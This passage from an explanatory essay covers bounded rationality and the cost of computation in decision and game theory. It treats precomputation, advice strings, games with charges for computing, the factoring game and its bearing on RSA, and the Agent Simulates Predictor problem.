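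With this preparation, most of the models reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the computation at question time. The benefit was largest for questions that were easy to predict from the background. With ample computation at question time, some models did slightly better without the notes, perhaps because the notes included distracting material. Lin and colleagues also asked ten questions about each background. They assumed that a token costs ten times as much while a user is waiting, and found that sharing the preparation cut the average cost per question by up to a factor of 2.5. Preparation was less worthwhile when there were few questions per background.

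The number of questions needed to justify preparing answers in advance depends heavily on the assumed price of tokens at question time relative to their price during preparation. Suppose preparation takes 20,000 tokens and reduces the work per question from 1,000 tokens to 200. Preparation breaks even after 25 questions if the prices are equal, but by the third question if tokens cost ten times as much at question time.

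Preparation can save memory as well as time. *Cartridges* (2025) describes training a compact replacement for the working memory that a model needs to answer questions about a long text. With the replacement, the answers were about as good and took 38.6 times less memory. Each text needs its own training, so this too is worthwhile only if there are enough questions about the text.

### Choosing a program before or after the input

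Halpern and Pass observe that when computation reduces the payoff, it matters whether an agent chooses its program before or after seeing the input. Suppose the agent must say whether a number is prime. For any particular number, a table with a single entry seems to be the best program, because either always answering "prime" or always answering "not prime" is right, and both take almost no time. An agent that chooses after seeing the number therefore always has a fast and correct program available, while one that chooses beforehand may have no fast program that does well on every number. If computation doesn't affect the payoff, the order makes no difference, because a program chosen beforehand can read the number and do whatever the agent would have done.

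This doesn't make hard numbers easy, because the agent doesn't know which of the two programs is right. If she thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or not, each program is worth (2 − 1,000)/2 = −$499 to her in the $2 version of the bet, so she should pass. To choose between them, she would have to test the number, which is the work the one-step program seemed to save. In Halpern and Pass's model, she knows that each program is fast but not whether it is right.

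The value of information also depends on whether the agent chooses her program before or after receiving it. In the safe example, Halpern and Pass let the agent choose after she hears the first 20 digits of the combination, so she can pick a program with those digits built in. For conversations, they make her choose beforehand. Her program then has to interpret every reply it might receive, and this work reduces her payoff.

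Complexity theorists study a case between storing the answers and working them out, called advice. A program receives an extra string of bits that may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. For example, all numbers with 40 binary digits come with the same string. Theorists limit the length of the advice but don't count the work of finding it.

With 2^40 bits of advice, a program can answer any yes-or-no question about 40-digit binary numbers, because the advice can be the complete table of answers. For primality, the four numbers 2, 13, 23 and 1,662,803 are enough. The Miller–Rabin test, the usual fast test for primes, checks n against a few randomly chosen numbers and occasionally mistakes a composite number for a prime. No composite number below 2^40 passes the test with all four of these numbers, and running it with them takes about 250 steps. The four numbers replace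 a table of 128 GiB, but finding them and checking that they always work took a lot of computation.

In 1978 Leonard Adleman proved that short advice can replace random choices in any fast procedure that is usually right. Short advice probably can't make every hard problem easy, though. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if it made satisfiability problems easy, a series of apparently harder problems would fall into a much smaller class, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

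With advice, a program can also answer questions that no program can answer alone. Suppose the input is a row of n ticks, and the question is whether program number n ever stops. One bit of advice for each input length gives the answer, but no program can work out all of those bits. The right advice exists in the same sense as the right one-step program for an unfamiliar number, but its existence doesn't help an agent that doesn't have it.

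Savage discussed a similar choice in 1954 using two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". A person who took the first to its extreme would choose a single policy for the rest of her life, with an act for everything she might ever observe. In standard theory this is the ideal way to decide. Savage called it utterly ridiculous as practical advice, because nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way, and he applied his theory to small, simplified problems instead. A complete lookup table is a policy of this kind. An agent who builds one for the numbers below 2^40 and then answers a thousand questions has used fewer than one in a billion of its entries. The break-even rule shows how much planning ahead is worthwhile.

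### Does a table replace a decision theory?

An agent with a good table can act well without calculating or even knowing any expected utilities. Under bounded optimality, this is not a defect, because a table is a program, and a program's value depends only on how well the agent does with it. The designer may still have had to do a lot of calculating, an objection Das raised to bounded optimality in general.

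The entries in the table don't have to come from decision theory. The walker might have learned to take her umbrella by getting wet, and evolution may have given animals useful reflexes without any calculation. A decision theorist can still ask whether such entries are good.

A stored table of answers doesn't specify which entries are worth storing, what to do about an input that isn't listed, or when to replace an entry. The designer could write a second table for those decisions, but would also need a way to choose its entries.

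A stored answer can go out of date when the payoffs change, and it can't be recalculated without them. With the walker's original payoffs, she should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%, so she can store that rule instead of an entry for every forecast. Then she buys a good raincoat, which raises the value of being caught in the rain without an umbrella from 0 to 6. At a 60% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home is now worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6, while taking it is still worth 5. She can work out that her rule is out of date only if she also kept the payoffs behind it. She can then redo the calculation once and leave the umbrella at home from then on.

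## What happens when other agents are computing too?

An opponent's behaviour often depends on the rule an agent uses to decide, whereas the rain never depended on the walker's umbrella rule. If a chess player knows how long his rival will think about each move, he can adjust his play, and she can then adjust hers. Game theorists look for points where this adjusting stops. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

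Halpern and Pass extend their single-agent model to games by having each player choose a machine, or program, that reads the player's private information and returns a move. A player's payoff depends on everyone's moves and on the complexity of everyone's machines. For example, she might care only about her own machine's running time, or she might be content as long as her machine is faster than her rival's.

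### Rock-paper-scissors with a charge for randomising

In rock-paper-scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both players 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with a probability of 1/3 for each move. Halpern and Pass add a charge of 1 for a program that always plays the same move and 2 for a program that randomises. The game then has no equilibrium:

1. Whatever program the opponent uses, randomising can't earn more on average than the best fixed move, because its payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of fixed moves. It also costs 1 more, so neither player will randomise.
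2. If both players use fixed moves, at least one of them isn't winning. She can switch to the move that beats her opponent's.

The same argument works if randomising costs only a millionth more than playing a fixed move.

In another version, the first 10,000 steps are free, whether or not the program uses them to toss coins. There is still no equilibrium, because a program limited to k tosses can only produce probabilities that are whole numbers divided by 2^k, and 1/3 is not one of them. But a program can get very close to 1/3. It can toss a coin twice and play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads. On two tails it starts again. If it plays rock whenever 10,000 tosses have not settled on a move, it will have to do so on average only once in 2^10,000 games. If both players use this program, neither can gain more than a minute amount by switching, so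 the missing equilibrium hardly matters here. With charges of 1 and 2, some player can always gain at least 1 by switching, which is as much as a win is worth.

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising does not itself reduce a player's payoff. Their proof assumes that the players choose from a finite set of deterministic machines, that there are finitely many possible inputs, and that a machine can compute the game's probabilities and payoffs. A player can then pick one of the machines at random, and only the one she runs counts against her payoff.

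Some machines can reduce a player's payoff more than others. Suppose that playing paper reduces it by 0.3, while playing the other moves and randomising don't reduce it at all. In equilibrium, both players choose rock 13 times in 30, paper 10 times and scissors 7 times. Paper is as common as it would be without the reduction, but scissors is rarer and rock is more common, so paper wins often enough to make up for the 0.3.

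It is debatable whether randomising is ever effortless. On the game theorist Robert Aumann's interpretation, players don't randomise, and the probabilities describe what each player believes about the other's fixed choice. But people who try to be unpredictable find it hard. Mark Walker and John Wooders found in 2001 that professional tennis players switch the direction of their serves too often to be random. Halpern and Pass suggest that a rough imitation of randomness may be good enough, if the distraction of looking for a pattern would hurt the receiver more than finding one would help him.

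### Buying a chess program

In *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai also let players randomise at no extra cost. Each strategy has a cost, which is subtracted from the player's payoff. In one example, two people prepare for a computer chess match with a prize of $100,000. Each can buy program A for $10,000 or the stronger program B for $50,000. White wins 55% of the time if both use A, 51% if both use B, 93% if White uses B against A, and 13% if White uses A against B. After paying for the programs, the players expect these amounts, in thousands of dollars, with White's first.

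| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| White buys A | 45, 35 | 3, 37 |
| White buys B | 43, −3 | 1, −1 |

The stronger program costs $40,000 more than the weaker one. It raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points whatever Black does, which is worth $38,000, so White doesn't buy it. It raises Black's chance by 42 points, which is worth $42,000, so Black does. As a result, Black wins 87% of the games, even though both players face the same prices and White has the advantage when the programs are equal.

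Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove that such games remain easy to analyse when two players compete for a fixed prize. Suppose each player paid the cost of her strategy to her opponent. Her best choice would stay the same, because she would pay the same amount as before and couldn't affect what her opponent paid her. But the two payoffs would add up to the prize, so standard methods would find the equilibrium, and players could reach it by following simple learning rules.

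The proof requires the cost of a strategy to depend only on the strategy. This holds if a player buys a program at a fixed price, but not if she rents a computer by the hour, because how long she needs it depends on her opponent's moves.

### The factoring game

Ben-Sasson and colleagues also describe a game that ordinary game theory gets wrong. Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob tries to find its prime factors. She pays him 1 if he succeeds, and he pays her 1 if he fails. In the theory, a strategy for Bob is any list of answers to the numbers he might receive. One such list contains all the right answers, so Bob always wins. In practice, Alice can send a random number with thousands of digits, and Bob will probably fail to factor it.

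A good model should let Alice win if factoring is hard and Bob win if it is easy. One could give Alice 10 seconds and Bob 100, but Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, have several objections to hard limits:

- Bob would lose everything if he took 101 seconds, though one more second would rarely matter so much in real life.
- The limits fit only one situation, and leave open how the result would change with faster computers.
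- A more general rule could give Bob t² seconds whenever Alice has t. That might fit what people do, but it would not explain why Bob stops.

They prefer to discount by computation time. If a player computes for t steps, then

discounted payoff = payoff × (1 − δ)^t

where δ is that player's discount rate per step. Payoffs are positive, so nobody benefits from stalling, and a player whose program never stops gets 0. Only a player's own steps count, because a player who has finished can do something else while the other is still computing.

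The rate per step depends on the speed of the player's computer, so a faster computer has the same effect as more patience. Suppose two players are equally impatient, and each loses half of the remaining payoff with every second that passes. One player's computer runs 10^6 steps a second and the other's runs 10^12, so their rates are about 0.7 × 10^−6 and 0.7 × 10^−12 per step. A computation of a billion steps takes the first player almost 17 minutes and leaves almost none of the payoff. The same computation takes the second player a thousandth of a second and leaves 99.9%.

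*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) applies discounting for computation time to chess, with 100 points for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. At a discount rate of 10^−12 per step, a program that searches for more than about 4.6 trillion steps gets less than 1 point even if it wins, so it would do better to resign at once. Searching every line to the end takes far more steps than that, so perfect play by this method is no longer an equilibrium.

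Discounting works well when delay hurts a player gradually. The older model is better when the player has a hard deadline, as a newspaper does when it has to plan its deliveries by 5 a.m.

### When Alice wins

In Fortnow and Santhanam's version of the factoring game, the winner gets 2 and the loser 1, before discounting. Alice's rate is ε and Bob's is ε^c, for some fixed c above 1. If ε is 10^−6 and c is 2, for example, Bob's rate is 10^−12. Fortnow and Santhanam then let both rates shrink toward 0, as they would if computers kept getting faster. They look for pairs of programs where neither player could make a lasting gain by switching to another program. Their theorem has two halves:

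- Suppose that, for every fast way of generating numbers, some polynomial-time method factors nearly all of them. Then, if c is large enough, Bob gets 2 and Alice gets 1 in every equilibrium.
- Suppose that, for some fast way of generating numbers, every polynomial-time method has a success rate that falls toward 0 as the numbers get longer. Then, for every c above 1, there is an equilibrium in which Alice gets 2 and Bob gets 1.

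"Fast" here means in time proportional to the length of the number. Factoring has to be hard on average, because Alice can't win with a few hard numbers that she can't find quickly.

Suppose the discount rates per step are 10^−6 for Alice and 10^−12 for Bob. Alice can send a random number about 50,000 binary digits long and, at one step per digit, keep 95% of her payoff. Bob gets 1 if he gives up at once. Even if he is certain to succeed, trying is better only if he can finish within about 690 billion steps, because after that a payoff of 2 is worth less than 1. If his method takes the square of the number's length, he needs 2.5 billion steps and keeps 99.75% of his 2. If it takes 10 trillion steps, he keeps less than 0.01%, so he should give up.

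The proof of the second half reverses this reasoning. A program that earned Bob noticeably more than giving up would have to factor a fair share of Alice's numbers before discounting used up the gain. It would therefore be a polynomial-time factoring method that often works, which contradicts the theorem's assumption that none exists.

Even if factoring is hard, there is another equilibrium in which Bob wins. Alice sends the number 2, and Bob's program would factor any number by brute force, however long it took. Alice can't gain by sending a harder number, because Bob would eventually factor that too. But his own payoff would have vanished by then, so he wouldn't want to carry out this threat. Fortnow and Santhanam argue that Alice moves first and can steer the game to the equilibrium she prefers. They leave open how to define equilibrium to exclude such threats.

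Discounting also penalizes computing time but not program size. If Bob could choose a new program each time the discount rates fell, he could use one with a built-in table of the factors of every number Alice might send, and he would always win. For numbers with 50,000 binary digits, the table would need about 2^50,000 entries. Fortnow and Santhanam exclude such tables by requiring Bob to keep the same program as the rates fall.

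### Is factoring hard?

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but by early December 2026 nobody had published a polynomial-time factoring method for ordinary computers. The question was in the news because anyone who could factor the product of two large primes could break RSA, the encryption system that much of the internet relies on. On 24 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentioned rumours that one or two AI companies had a polynomial-time method, then crossed the comment out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). A week later, no AI company had publicly claimed to have broken RSA, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. Metz, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, also reported no practical break.

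People can factor larger numbers than before. In September 2026, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to help factor an RSA challenge number 896 binary digits long, The Straits Times reports. The computation took about ten days on thousands of powerful chips. Online banking commonly uses numbers with 2,048 binary digits. Factoring one of those would take tens of billions of times as much work, or about a billion years on the same chips, by the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the fastest published method for large numbers.

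On present evidence, Alice should win against a Bob with ordinary computers. The theorem is about which methods exist, but a real Bob can only use a method he knows, so if somebody had a fast method and kept it secret, most Bobs would still have to give up.

A large quantum computer would change the result, because it could run the polynomial-time factoring method that Peter Shor found in 1994. In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a machine with fewer than a million qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could factor a 2,048-bit number in less than a week (Jacobs, *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*). Quantum computers at the time had hundreds or thousands of qubits.

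### Naming the largest number

Discounting can also create an equilibrium in a game that otherwise has none. Suppose two players each name a whole number. The larger number wins 100, and a tie gives both players 50. Without discounting, there is no equilibrium, because whatever number a player names, her opponent can name a larger one. Choosing at random doesn't help her, because her opponent can name a number so large that he almost always wins.

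Fortnow lets the players submit programs that can read each other's code, an idea that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player's program does the following:

1. If the other program is the expected partner, name 1.
2. Otherwise, run the other program and name its number plus 1.

Both programs name 1, and each player gets 50 minus a small discount for the time spent reading. If reading takes 1,000 steps at a rate of 10^−12 per step, the discount is 0.00000005. A player who submits a different program gets 0, because her program either never stops or names a number smaller than her opponent's.

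In Fortnow and Santhanam's later model, the programs can't read each other, and a longer number takes longer to write. Suppose both players plan to stop when discounting has left 80% of the payoff, so that each expects 40. Either could get almost 80 by writing one more digit, so neither will stop there, or at any other point where there is still much to win. Fortnow and Santhanam find that in the limit both players always end up with 0, unless one of them has a known advantage in speed. With discount rates of 10^−6 and 10^−12, for example, the faster player can write a number with a billion digits and keep 99.9% of the prize, while the slower player would lose almost all of it by writing one as long.

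Both models discount time in the same way, but a program can respond to its opponent's code only in the first. This lets the players threaten to name a larger number without having to name it. However, each program recognises only its exact partner, so if a peaceful player writes her own program to name 1, the other program will name 2 and take everything. Fortnow also proves that in most finite games, programs that read each other can sustain nearly any outcome that gives each player more than the opponent could limit them to. Splitting the pot is therefore only one of many possible results of Fortnow's model.

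### Agent Simulates Predictor

In a problem that Gary Drescher devised, computing is free and an agent still does worse by doing more of it. She faces the boxes of Newcomb's problem, where the opaque box is full only if a predictor expected her to take it alone. The second box holds $1,000, so the payoffs are:

| | He expects her to take one box | He expects her to take both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
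| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent, but he understands how she makes decisions. She has enough power to simulate him step by step. Once she has done so, she knows whether the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more either way, so she takes both. The predictor can work out that an agent who simulates him will reason this way, so he leaves the opaque box empty, and she gets $1,000. An agent who is too weak to simulate him and takes only the opaque box gets $1,000,000.

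This is consistent with Good's theorem on free evidence, which applies only when finding out has no side effects. Here the predictor empties the box because he expects the agent to find out his prediction and act on it. Schwarz's example of looking out of the window works the same way.

In Vladimir Slepnev's proof-based version of the problem, the predictor has stronger axioms but can search only short proofs, while the agent has weaker axioms and much more time. She looks for a proof that some act leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down, and takes the first act she finds a proof for. She ends up taking both boxes and getting $1,000. One could defend her choice, because she can't prove from her own axioms that the predictor's are consistent, and so has no proof that he is reliable.

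A common reply is that the agent should decide how to use the simulation before she runs it. The forum post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* works this out for an agent who uses a logical inductor, the reasoner that sets prices for mathematical claims. She runs the inductor briefly and uses the results to choose a policy, a rule for acting on what she computes later. The predictor has time to repeat this stage, so he can tell which policy she will choose. She doesn't yet know his prediction, and the policy of taking only the opaque box has the higher expected payoff, so she chooses it and gets the $1,000,000.

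The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the opaque box. If he puts in $1,000,000 whenever she is at least 95% likely to take only that box, she can take both boxes 5% of the time and average $1,000,050. If he instead puts in an amount proportional to that probability, lowering it by one percentage point costs her $10,000 and gains her about $10, so she should always take only the opaque box.

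The post calls this solution a "dirty trick". The first stage has to last long enough for the agent to form sensible beliefs but end before she can compute the prediction, and the post gives no general rule for when to stop it. The trick is also risky when the other side can use it. Suppose two drivers are heading for each other, and each would rather the other swerved. A driver who commits to going straight wins if the other finds out in time and swerves. Each has a reason to commit before working out what the other will do, and if both commit, they crash.
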